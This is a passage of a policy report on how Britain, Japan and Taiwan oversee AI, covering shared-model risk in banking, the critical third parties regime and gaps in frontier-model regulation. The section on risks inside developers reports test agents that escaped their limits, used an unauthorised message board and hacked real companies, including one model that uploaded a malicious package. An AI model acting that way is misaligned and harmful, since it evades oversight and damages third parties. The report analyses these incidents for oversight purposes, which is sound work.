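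The arguments for pooling mostly concern testing models, while those for in-house experts mostly concern judging how people use them. A shared team could therefore test general-purpose models and help with unusual technical problems, while each regulator kept enough people to recognise when it needed a test, ask for the right one and apply the result to its sector. A large regulator might need dozens of specialists, as at Ofcom. A small one might manage with one or two, provided its senior managers listened to them.

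Britain already has some of the expertise needed. In health care, four national bodies, including the medicines regulator and the inspectorate of hospitals and care homes, run a joint service that explains the rules on AI to developers and to the organisations that use it. The service pools advice but not testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has testers, but its main task is to examine the most advanced models, and many harmful systems are much simpler. A scoring tool that rejects job applicants, for example, may use methods that AISI has no reason to study.

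A shared team for regulators would therefore need specialists in ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, and a fair way to choose between requests. Regulators could reserve some of the team's time for the smallest regulators, or let a committee of regulators set its priorities. Without such a rule, the regulators with the most experts of their own would probably make the most requests and get the most help.

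## Many regulated firms relying on the same few AI models

A shared testing team could find a fault in a model once and warn every regulator whose firms use it, but someone must first notice that those firms depend on the same model. Critics of hub-and-spoke oversight say sector regulators cannot see this shared risk. Finance is the hardest test of that claim because its regulators are among the strongest. The Bank of England has a Financial Policy Committee, set up after the 2008 crisis, to look for dangers to the whole financial system.

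### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks license the same general-purpose model to check payments for fraud. Each bank tests the model, estimates a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and keeps enough staff to check urgent payments by hand. Each reasonably concludes that its own use is safe. The table compares these banks with ten that use unrelated but equally reliable models.

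| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank has a failure this year | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of banks with a failure per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one bank has a failure this year | About 18% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten have a failure this year | About 1 in 100 million billion | 2% |

If the ten banks share a model, one event is enough to make them all fail in the same year, whereas with unrelated models ten separate 2 percent events would all have to happen. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time sees only the figures in the first two rows, which are the same in both cases.

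The banks' emergency plans can fail together too. Suppose each of the ten banks handles 8 percent of the country's payments. If one has to slow down, most people will hardly notice, but if all ten do, 80 percent of payments will be late. If every bank plans to hire extra staff from the same contractor, and the contractor can supply only two banks at once, eight of the plans will fail.

A fault in the model's judgement is harder to notice than an outage and could last for months, for example if the model kept classifying one type of fraudulent payment as safe. A criminal who discovered the weakness at one bank could exploit it at the other nine. Banks that compared their results would find them the same, and might take the agreement as evidence that the model was right.

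Real banks are less alike than this because they add their own data, thresholds and checks, so a fault in a shared model would affect some more than others. Sharing a model also makes a year with any failure much rarer, as the right-hand column shows. Regulators still worry about shared models because ten simultaneous failures can do far more than ten times the damage of one.

British financial firms already depend heavily on outside suppliers for AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are the ones that matter most to a firm. The figure doesn't measure how many firms use the same supplier, but the previous survey, in 2024, found that three companies made up 44% of the model providers that firms named.

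The regulators had noticed this risk well before the latest survey. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the Bank's work in a letter to Parliament (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee named operational risks from AI suppliers as one of its four concerns about AI. The AI Consortium, a group of regulators and firms, was studying dependence on a few model providers. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

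### The regime for critical third parties

A financial regulator can tell a firm, such as a bank, to choose its suppliers carefully and prepare for their failure, but it normally cannot give orders to the suppliers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created an exception for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK's financial system or confidence in it.

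The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate after consulting each supplier and three regulators: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA. It considers how much the financial system depends on the supplier's services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. According to HM Treasury (2024), designation lets the three regulators set and enforce rules for the supplier, gather information from it and investigate it.

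Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* reports that a designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, much like the general principles that apply to financial firms. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says the supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, assess its own compliance, and report incidents to regulators and affected firms. The regulators can also require a review by an outside expert. By contrast, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's oversight of frontier AI.

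The Treasury made its first designations three years after the act. From 13 July 2026, the regime covered four companies that provide cloud services for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because many institutions manage investments with its software. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

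Google and Microsoft also sell AI, but their designation puts only the services on which the financial system depends under the regulators' supervision. If several banks used a model through a designated cloud company, the regulators might be able to check that the company could keep the service running, but they would have much less basis for asking how the developer had trained the model.

The regime is also better suited to outages than to hidden faults, because it deals with failures and disruptions of a supplier's service. It fits a case where ten banks lose access to their fraud checks on the same morning, but it would probably do nothing about a biased loan-screening model that ran without interruption.

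The 2023 act does not exclude AI developers, and Breeden confirmed that the Treasury could designate one if the failure of its services would endanger financial stability. The Treasury had some reason to hold back, since it wants to keep the list short, and a bank may be able to replace a model faster than it can move all its data to another cloud company. In April Breeden also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, although the risk could grow quickly.

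That reasoning is getting weaker as firms give outside AI more important work. Changing models is also difficult, because a bank has to test the replacement before relying on it, and other banks may want the same replacement at the same time. The EU may act sooner than Britain. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision through the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

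### The Treasury Committee's complaint

Parliament had pressed the Treasury to use the regime. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, began an inquiry in February 2025. It published its report on 20 January 2026 and the official replies on 16 April, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. All three rejected that description, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

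The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. It asked the Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year. It also said existing rules already required financial firms to manage the risks of their technology, including AI.

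The committee also called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. In a stress test, a regulator works out whether banks would survive an imagined crisis. Breeden agreed that such exercises were valuable but did not promise a separate test for AI. She wrote that the Bank of England was studying AI scenarios to inform its existing stress tests and working to include AI in its tests of how firms handle cyberattacks and other disruption. A disruption test could reveal the problem in the ten-bank example, but only if the test assumed that all ten banks lost the model at the same time.

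In its reply, the FCA relied on rules that do not mention AI, mainly its Consumer Duty towards retail customers and its rules on senior managers' accountability. It also pointed to a service that lets firms experiment with AI, and to a review of AI's effect on retail finance led by one of its officials, Sheldon Mills. In October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing services.

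The Bank of England takes a similar approach. In 2023 it issued principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including both traditional statistical models and AI. Breeden wrote that the Bank planned to build on these principles in 2026, and that AI was among its priorities for supervising banks that year.

The regulators had done enough work that their objection to "wait and see" was fair, but most of that work either concerned each firm's own use of AI or consisted of studying the system as a whole. Designation was the clearest way to act directly on a supplier that many firms shared, and the Treasury had not used it when the replies came out. By early December it had designated the main cloud companies but no AI developers, roughly half of what the committee wanted.

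Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector used more AI.

### London's response to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. This raised a different shared risk, that attackers with a similar model could look for flaws in software that many banks ran, regardless of which AI those banks used, if any. The old systems still common in banking were a particular worry.

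The Bank of England put Anthropic's Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which it co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, and of the group's AI taskforce. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre were to send representatives. Financial firms also belong to the group, so the Bank did not need a new body to bring everyone together.

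After the group met later that month, its chairs announced that the industry was prepared. James reports in *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group* that firms agreed they would need to use AI to defend themselves and look for ways to automate their response to attacks. The group encouraged firms to read guidance from an international body through which financial firms share information about threats.

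The FCA, the Treasury and the Bank of England sounded more worried in a joint statement on 15 May. They said that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and they wanted firms to fix more vulnerabilities and do so faster, check the software they got from others, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

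A note at the end said the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations. Banks still could not ignore it, because it relied on resilience rules that regulators can already enforce. Bailey (2026) wrote in the *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank of England requires banks to prove their resilience through stress tests and simulated attacks on their systems.

The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes another forum, which the Bank set up in July, where important banks and payment or trading systems can compare their experience of using frontier AI for defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. Membership is limited to institutions in UK-headquartered groups, but the Bank publishes the main findings for others to learn from.

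The regulators had far less power over Anthropic. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the company agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities chaired by Andrew Bailey, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Bailey had requested the briefing as governor of the Bank of England. The briefing was useful, but Anthropic gave it voluntarily.

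British officials could also learn about the model from AISI, which was assessing it. Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting on risks* reports that the government was considering standardised tests for AI models used by banks, because the Bank of England had warned that voluntary monitoring was neither frequent nor systematic enough. In his July letter, Bailey said the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment. The Bank had no power to require such tests itself.

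The critical third party regime covers services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, but the main danger from Mythos was that similar capabilities would help people attack the sector. Designating Anthropic under the regime would therefore not have solved this problem. Whether anyone else in government has the powers to address it is a wider question about frontier models.

| Company | What the UK's financial regulators can do |
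|---|---|
| A bank | Make rules, demand tests of its resilience, order changes and impose fines |
| A designated supplier | Make and enforce rules, gather information and investigate, but only for its critical services to finance |
| An AI developer that the Treasury has not designated | Ask for help, and press banks to demand better terms from it |

The regulators cannot see some decisions at all when customers bypass financial firms. If someone asks a chatbot where to put their savings, there may be no bank for the FCA to supervise. In July Sheldon Mills said that Britain should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating, because they influence people's decisions about money (Stanciuc (2026), in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*).

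### The same problem in Tokyo and Taipei

Japan's Financial Services Agency also works mainly through the firms it licenses. In a March 2025 discussion paper, it favoured applying existing law to AI and warned that financial institutions could fall behind if they were too cautious about using it. The agency can give orders to banks, and the Banking Act also lets it demand reports from the companies banks outsource work to and inspect them, though these companies may refuse if they have good reason.

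This power could help the agency examine a company that runs a fraud-checking system for a bank. It is less clear that the power would apply to a developer that only sells the bank access to a general-purpose model. The power is also based on an individual bank's contract, whereas Britain designates suppliers based on their importance to the whole system.

For anything beyond that, Japan would have to rely on a request from the AI Strategic Headquarters, which probably carries more weight than a letter from a financial regulator but is no more binding. Japan is also a member of the Financial Stability Board, so its authorities could benefit from the briefing Bailey arranged.

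Taiwan is not a member. Its Financial Supervisory Commission issued non-binding AI guidelines in June 2024 that cover matters such as fairness, security and the explanation of decisions. The commission must now also apply MODA's risk framework.

The framework has one advantage for detecting shared risks. A regulator reviews one use of AI at a time across its whole field, so the commission would consider fraud checks at all ten banks together and could discover that they had the same developer. It would then have to seek changes through the banks, because the AI Basic Act puts no duties on developers.

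Financial regulators in all three places can therefore demand a great deal from a bank, but they have less power over companies further up its supply chain. Britain has gone furthest in giving regulators direct authority over shared suppliers, though it has not yet used that authority on a specialist AI developer.

### Sectors with weaker regulators

Some other regulators have their own ways of reaching suppliers. If ten British hospitals use the same diagnostic program, the medicines regulator can deal with the company that makes it and may require checks before the program goes on sale, so it can intervene earlier than a financial regulator. It has less authority over the developer of any general-purpose model the program is built on, because that developer may not have made a medical device.

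The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend something like the financial regime to other fields. It would let regulators of essential services such as energy, transport and health care designate critical suppliers and impose security duties on them. These duties would cover cyberattacks and disruption, but not poor outputs from a model. The amendment Smith described would go further by letting ministers inspect AI companies.

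The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms to find out which AI tools they share, but no regulator surveys employers this way. If ten large employers used the same tool to score applicants, and the tool misjudged someone's voice, that person could be rejected from ten jobs for the same bad reason. Each employer would see only one weak candidate, and without a survey, nobody would be in a good position to connect the ten rejections.

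## Whether frontier-model risks fall between regulators

From a survey, a regulator can learn which AI models firms have bought, but not what is happening with a model that nobody outside the developer has used yet. Frontier models can do serious harm at that stage, and critics of hub-and-spoke oversight argue that no regulator is responsible for preventing it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some serious risks arise while a developer builds, tests or internally uses a model.
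2. Sector regulators have power only over firms in their sector, or over uses of AI there.
3. Developing a model belongs to no regulated sector.
4. The coordinating body cannot compel developers.

If all four are true, it seems nobody can require a developer to test a model, report an accident or halt its work.

### Premise 1: some serious risks arise inside the developer

A model can be dangerous before its developer sells it. In training, it may pick up abilities that nobody intended, such as skill at planning a biological attack, and anyone who steals its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) gets those abilities too. Developers also test models on dangerous tasks, and these tests can go wrong. Staff may put a new model to work inside the company, with access to the company's code and computers, well before the public can use it.

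Several AI tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. In one that July, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through an unauthorised message board, escaped the limits of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister.

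Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar intrusions.

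In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had reported an incident of its own. In the incidents he described, operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement. He also cited AISI tests showing that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase each year. An agent that can work alone for longer can also go further wrong before anyone checks on it.

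The risks of internal use are less certain. On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. AISI did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. It believed that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

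Most harm from an accident like those of 2026 would still fall on organisations that have their own legal duties. A hospital, for example, must already protect its patients' records and keep its services running, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. On this view, regulators should make hospitals and banks secure and need not worry about where an attack starts.

British financial regulators took a similar approach to Mythos. It is sensible but limited, because a hospital can only defend itself. It would have to withstand every mistake by every developer, whereas the developer could have prevented the intrusion by checking one internet connection. Hospitals could do little about a biological attack planned with a stolen model except treat the victims.

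This premise is about technology, so it also holds in Japan and Taiwan. The companies that disclosed these incidents are based elsewhere, but an agent on the internet can break into a server in Tokyo as easily as one in San Francisco.

### Premise 2: sector regulators' powers stop at their sector

The powers of the FCA and the medicines regulator depend on a link to a firm, product or service in their own field. The Treasury's power to designate suppliers that many financial firms share also depends on a link to those firms.

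Regulators can still influence developers through their customers. If the regulators of finance, medicines and energy all told firms to buy only models that had passed an independent test, developers who wanted those customers would have good reason to arrange one. This could work well for a model about to go on sale, but it would do much less about one that a developer used only for its own research.

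Customers may also have too little bargaining power to make demands of developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations often have less power and fewer resources. A small hospital trust that cannot negotiate over liability is unlikely to get a developer to change how it tests models.

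Japan's sector ministries have the same limit, because their licences and safety standards apply to banks, vehicles or medical devices. Taiwan's regulators have at least been told to look for dangerous capabilities, which are in MODA's table of risks. But they consult the table only after listing the current and planned uses of AI in their field. A model in training, with no planned use in any particular field, may not appear on any regulator's list.

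### Premise 3: developing a model belongs to no regulated sector

No British regulator licenses AI development in the way the FCA licenses financial services. But AI developers handle personal data, compete with other businesses, sell to consumers and employ people, and cross-sector regulators enforce the law in each of these areas.

Data protection law has had the most effect on developers so far. The ICO got ten of them to change their practices in 2026, and it can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Since the text used to train a large model normally includes some personal data, such an order could interrupt training. Italy's data protection authority used this kind of power in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. But the dispute was about privacy and the protection of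 children, so OpenAI could satisfy the authority without making its model less useful to a hacker.

The CMA can fine companies that mislead consumers and impose rules of conduct on the largest digital firms. It could probably act against a developer that lied to customers about a safety test, but it has no clear power to require the test.

Workplace safety law may go further than either. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside the company, as far as is reasonably practicable, from health and safety risks created by its work. Inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious personal injury. A laboratory in London arguably breaks this law if it carelessly trains a model that can help people make biological weapons. This would be a novel use of the act, and the Health and Safety Executive would have to show that the training itself created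 a risk of injury. The act would be little help against an agent that copied a company's files without injuring anyone.

Breese reports that Narayan also cited copyright law, saying during Labour's 2026 conference that it already made developing a frontier language model in Britain illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer may train on its own or licensed material, and one that copies other people's work without permission mainly risks being sued by the owners. Copyright makes training in Britain expensive, but a developer that paid for every licence could train a dangerous model without infringing copyright.

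Frontier-model risks do fall between regulators in the sense that no regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to build, test or release. Several regulators can still act against a developer over its handling of data, its treatment of consumers, or injuries.

Japan's legislation deals with development more directly. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the duty to cooperate covers developers. Officials can also study cases in which developing or using AI has infringed citizens' rights through "inappropriate methods", which could include a careless test that exposed people's data. In June 2023, Japan's data protection commission cautioned a developer, OpenAI, about collecting sensitive personal data without consent.

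In Taiwan, AI development arguably does belong to a sector, because MODA is responsible for the digital industry. That gives MODA a reason to talk to developers but no power to inspect their models. The Act's provisions for AI research and development, which Tseng and Cheng summarise in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, all encourage developers, through training for specialists, subsidies, tax incentives, infrastructure, places to experiment, and cooperation between government, companies and other countries.

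### Premise 4: the coordinating body cannot compel developers

Britain's Cabinet Office took over AI strategy in July 2026 but gained no power to order a developer to test a model. Ministers have two older powers that might affect a developer. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block the takeover of an AI company or attach conditions to it. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in an emergency, including ones that prohibit particular activities.

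Neither act is much use for routine oversight. The power to block takeovers applies only when a developer is changing hands, and ministers can make emergency regulations only when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. Ministers would do better to learn of near misses months before an emergency, but neither act requires developers to report them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the Headquarters ask companies for cooperation and requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. Together, these provisions could be read as a duty to answer the Headquarters' questions, but the Act sets no penalty for a developer that stays silent and gives officials no power to stop its work. Taiwan's three coordinating bodies have no powers over companies under the AI Basic Act.

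A coordinating body may not need compulsion if developers cooperate anyway. Britain's experience with AISI is the best test of this.

### How AISI's voluntary access works

AISI gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides which version to share and for how long. AISI's scientists then give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system built for the test, and try to get around its safeguards. They can tell the developer what they found, but the developer decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned.

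The arrangement dates from the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and some developers never fully took part. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

Ministers have been reluctant to say which companies give AISI early access to their models. In January 2026, an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested. This discretion may encourage companies to share unfinished models, but it also prevents Parliament from finding out which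 companies do not share them.

The arrangement came under strain that autumn. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), citing other reports, wrote that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

British ministers then held talks with developers and the US government to keep AISI's access, both at a gathering of AI leaders that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and around the United Nations General Assembly in New York. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had kept its access and was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which left unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over the models they had reportedly withheld. The US government's involvement in the talks suggests that AISI's access may depend on it as well as on the companies.

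Voluntary access can fail even when a developer grants it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that it does not guarantee that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Testing shortly before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during training, and it may miss risks from the way a developer uses the model internally.

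Developers may also control what the public learns from outside tests. Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But readers have to trust the evaluated company to remove only what is dangerous.

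AISI's independence is also at risk. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. AISI needs developers' permission to do its main job, so it has a reason to avoid annoying them, even if its scientists never soften a finding.

The best argument for the voluntary system is that cooperation can be more informative than compulsion. Engineers who want to help can explain odd behaviour or provide a version of the model without its safeguards, so that AISI can see what it can do, whereas engineers acting under a court order might do the minimum. AISI's findings on cyber tasks show that ministers can learn a lot from voluntary cooperation.

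By the end of November, the government was still relying on requests. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. More money may make AISI more useful to developers, but it still has no right to a model that a developer withholds.

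### The ten gaps that MPs found

The most detailed official case that something is missing is *Guardrails for growth*, which the business committee published on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

| Gap | What is missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risks | Definitions of which harms matter and how much risk is too much |
| Access to models | A statutory power to obtain a model for testing |
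| Independent verification | Outside checks on what developers say about safety |
| Internal use, training and containment | Controls on a model before its release, including enforceable measures to contain it |
| Evidence before release | A requirement to show that a model is safe before releasing it |
| Incident reporting | A duty on developers to report incidents |
| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt a model's deployment |
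| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards where a developer cannot take a model back |
| Liability and redress | Adequate ways to hold someone responsible and compensate people |
| Whistleblowers | Adequate protection for people who raise concerns |

Witnesses at the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's hearing on 13 October included AI researchers, policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

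Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5 percent. This secondhand estimate from one person would be a weak basis for a law, but the case for closing most of the gaps doesn't depend on it.

The evidence of a regulatory gap is clearest in incident reporting. The public learned of the summer's intrusions largely because developers chose to disclose them, and nobody knows how many others went unreported. On 4 September Onwurah asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Five weeks later Narayan said the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. Burnham's proposed international guardrails, announced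 on 30 November, include prompt reporting by developers, but they are a starting point for negotiation and are not binding.

The refusals reported in September and the ones that MPs complained about in 2024 are good evidence for the gap in access to models. The worry about internal use is based on AISI's letter, which is strong evidence that developers use AI to build AI but much weaker evidence that they will lose control of it. Even so, outsiders would need information about internal use to find out whether the danger was growing.

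Nobody in Britain can order a developer to halt a model on general safety grounds, so the need for a power to stop is harder to illustrate with events. The other powers would be weaker without it, because an inspector's discovery of a dangerous fault is of little use if the developer can ignore it. A power to stop would also depend on the missing definitions, since a developer could fairly ask what level of risk it had exceeded.

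Irreversible release is a problem mainly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can switch off a faulty model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall thousands of downloaded copies. The committee noted that Chinese developers were releasing more and more open-weight models, which were easy to adopt and difficult to control. It also cited a warning from MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, about hostile actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

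The gaps in compensation and whistleblowing have less to do with how work is divided between regulators. A country could set up a powerful AI regulator and still leave victims without compensation, and it could protect an engineer who reported a dangerous test without setting one up. The other eight gaps mostly support the argument that nobody in Britain can compel a frontier developer to act safely.

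### One accident in three countries

An accident like those of 2026 illustrates the argument. Suppose an American developer is testing how well a new agent can find security weaknesses. The agent's instructions describe its targets as simulated, but someone has left the test computer connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a real online shop's server and copies its customer records. The developer notices two weeks later and tells no one.

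The table shows what the authorities could do if the shop were in Britain, Japan or Taiwan.

| | United Kingdom | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a report from the developer | The ICO, if data protection law covers the test; AISI can only ask | The data protection commission, if its law covers the test; the Headquarters can only ask | Ministries that enforce data protection law, if it covers the test; the strategy committee can only ask |
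| Inspect the developer | The ICO on the same condition, or police investigating a crime | The commission on the same condition, or police | Those ministries on the same condition, or police |
| Order the tests to stop for safety reasons | Nobody with a clear power | Nobody with a clear power | Nobody with a clear power |

The condition about data protection law may not be met. British law covers a company with no office in the country mainly when it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The developer may well sell a chatbot to people in Britain, but it did not copy the shop's records in order to serve or monitor them, so its lawyers could argue that the ICO had no jurisdiction. If the agent had copied only product designs, no personal data would be involved and the ICO would have no case.

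The shop is much easier to deal with. In Britain, it must normally tell the ICO within 72 hours of discovering a breach that puts people at risk, and Japan's commission also requires reports of serious breaches. These duties could reveal the intrusion, but only if the shop noticed it. Even then, the shop might see an unfamiliar internet address and not know that the intruder was an AI agent being tested.

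Police could investigate in all three places, because breaking into computers is a crime in each. But the offences generally require intent, and the staff who set up the test thought the targets were simulated, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone meant to enter the shop's server. Criminal law is better suited to a developer that knew about the connection and carried on.

If AISI had run the test, as it did in the incident it reported, the government would be in a far stronger position, even with the same agent and damage. Because AISI is part of the government, ministers could demand an explanation the same day and suspend the work.

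No public body in any of the three places has a clear power to make a private developer test a frontier model for safety, report a dangerous accident or halt a risky experiment. But data protection authorities and the police can sometimes demand information, and a data protection order can stop some kinds of work, so the conclusion that nobody can require anything of a private developer is too broad.

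### Legal power and reach over foreign developers

A new law could supply the missing powers but could not by itself make a foreign company obey. The business committee noted that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A central AI authority would have the same difficulty as the FCA or the ICO, because its inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas unless the company or the US authorities cooperated.

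The picture agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English courts. According to Breese, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK, and dropped its claim about training. Getty had a copyright law to rely on, but it did not help with copying done abroad.

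Reach varies with what the developer has in the country:

| Situation | What a new British power could achieve | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests a model at its London office | Inspectors could enter, demand records and stop the test | Very little |
| A foreign developer sells a model in Britain | Ministers could require tests and reports as a condition of sale | The developer might withhold the model |
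| A foreign developer uses a model internally, abroad | Ministers could put pressure on its British business | Inspectors could not enter without help from another government |
| A foreign developer publishes open weights | Ministers could restrict firms that host or use the model in Britain | Copies would remain available elsewhere |

More power would clearly help where a developer has staff and offices in Britain, because inspectors could question its employees and a court could seize its property. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other leading developers have offices there.

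A country can also regulate companies through their sales. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developers are based. British data protection law works in a similar way, and in 2025 an appeal tribunal accepted the ICO's argument that the law could cover Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Conditions on sales work if the country's customers are worth more to the company than the cost of complying.

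They are least effective against risks that arise before there is a product to sell. Narayan has said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. If he is right, a power that covers only training in Britain would not reach the projects that worry people most. He has also acknowledged the problem with open models, saying in his October speech that their spread made it "impossible to be an isolated island" (Narayan).

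Japan and Taiwan have the same difficulty with American and Chinese developers. Both also have their own AI developers, and the only obstacle to overseeing those is that regulators lack the legal authority. Japan's parliament could let officials inspect a laboratory in Tokyo without anyone else's agreement. Taiwan has unusual influence abroad because its factories make most of the advanced chips that frontier developers use, but threatening to withhold them would endanger its main industry and its relations with the United States.

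All three governments depend on the countries where developers are based to oversee work that happens entirely abroad. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The United States and China are both members, so an agreement could cover most frontier developers if both governments wrote it into law. Taiwan is not a member and would have no vote on the terms.

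## Stronger coordination or a new regulator

A British law could do little about AI work that happens entirely abroad, but it could fix many weaknesses at home, such as the lack of a regulator for hiring. Three of the main remedies would strengthen hub-and-spoke oversight, and two would create a new regulator.

| Remedy | What it adds | Failure it would cure | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
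| Legal duty on regulators to follow common principles | A reason in law to consider AI | Regulators that ignore AI or doubt they may act on it | Anything outside their remits |
| Duty on the coordinating body to find and assign gaps | Someone who must look for gaps and name a regulator for each | Gaps nobody notices; cases that each regulator leaves to another | Gaps that only Parliament can close |
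| Power of direction | Orders to regulators | Delay and disagreement | Powers that no regulator has |
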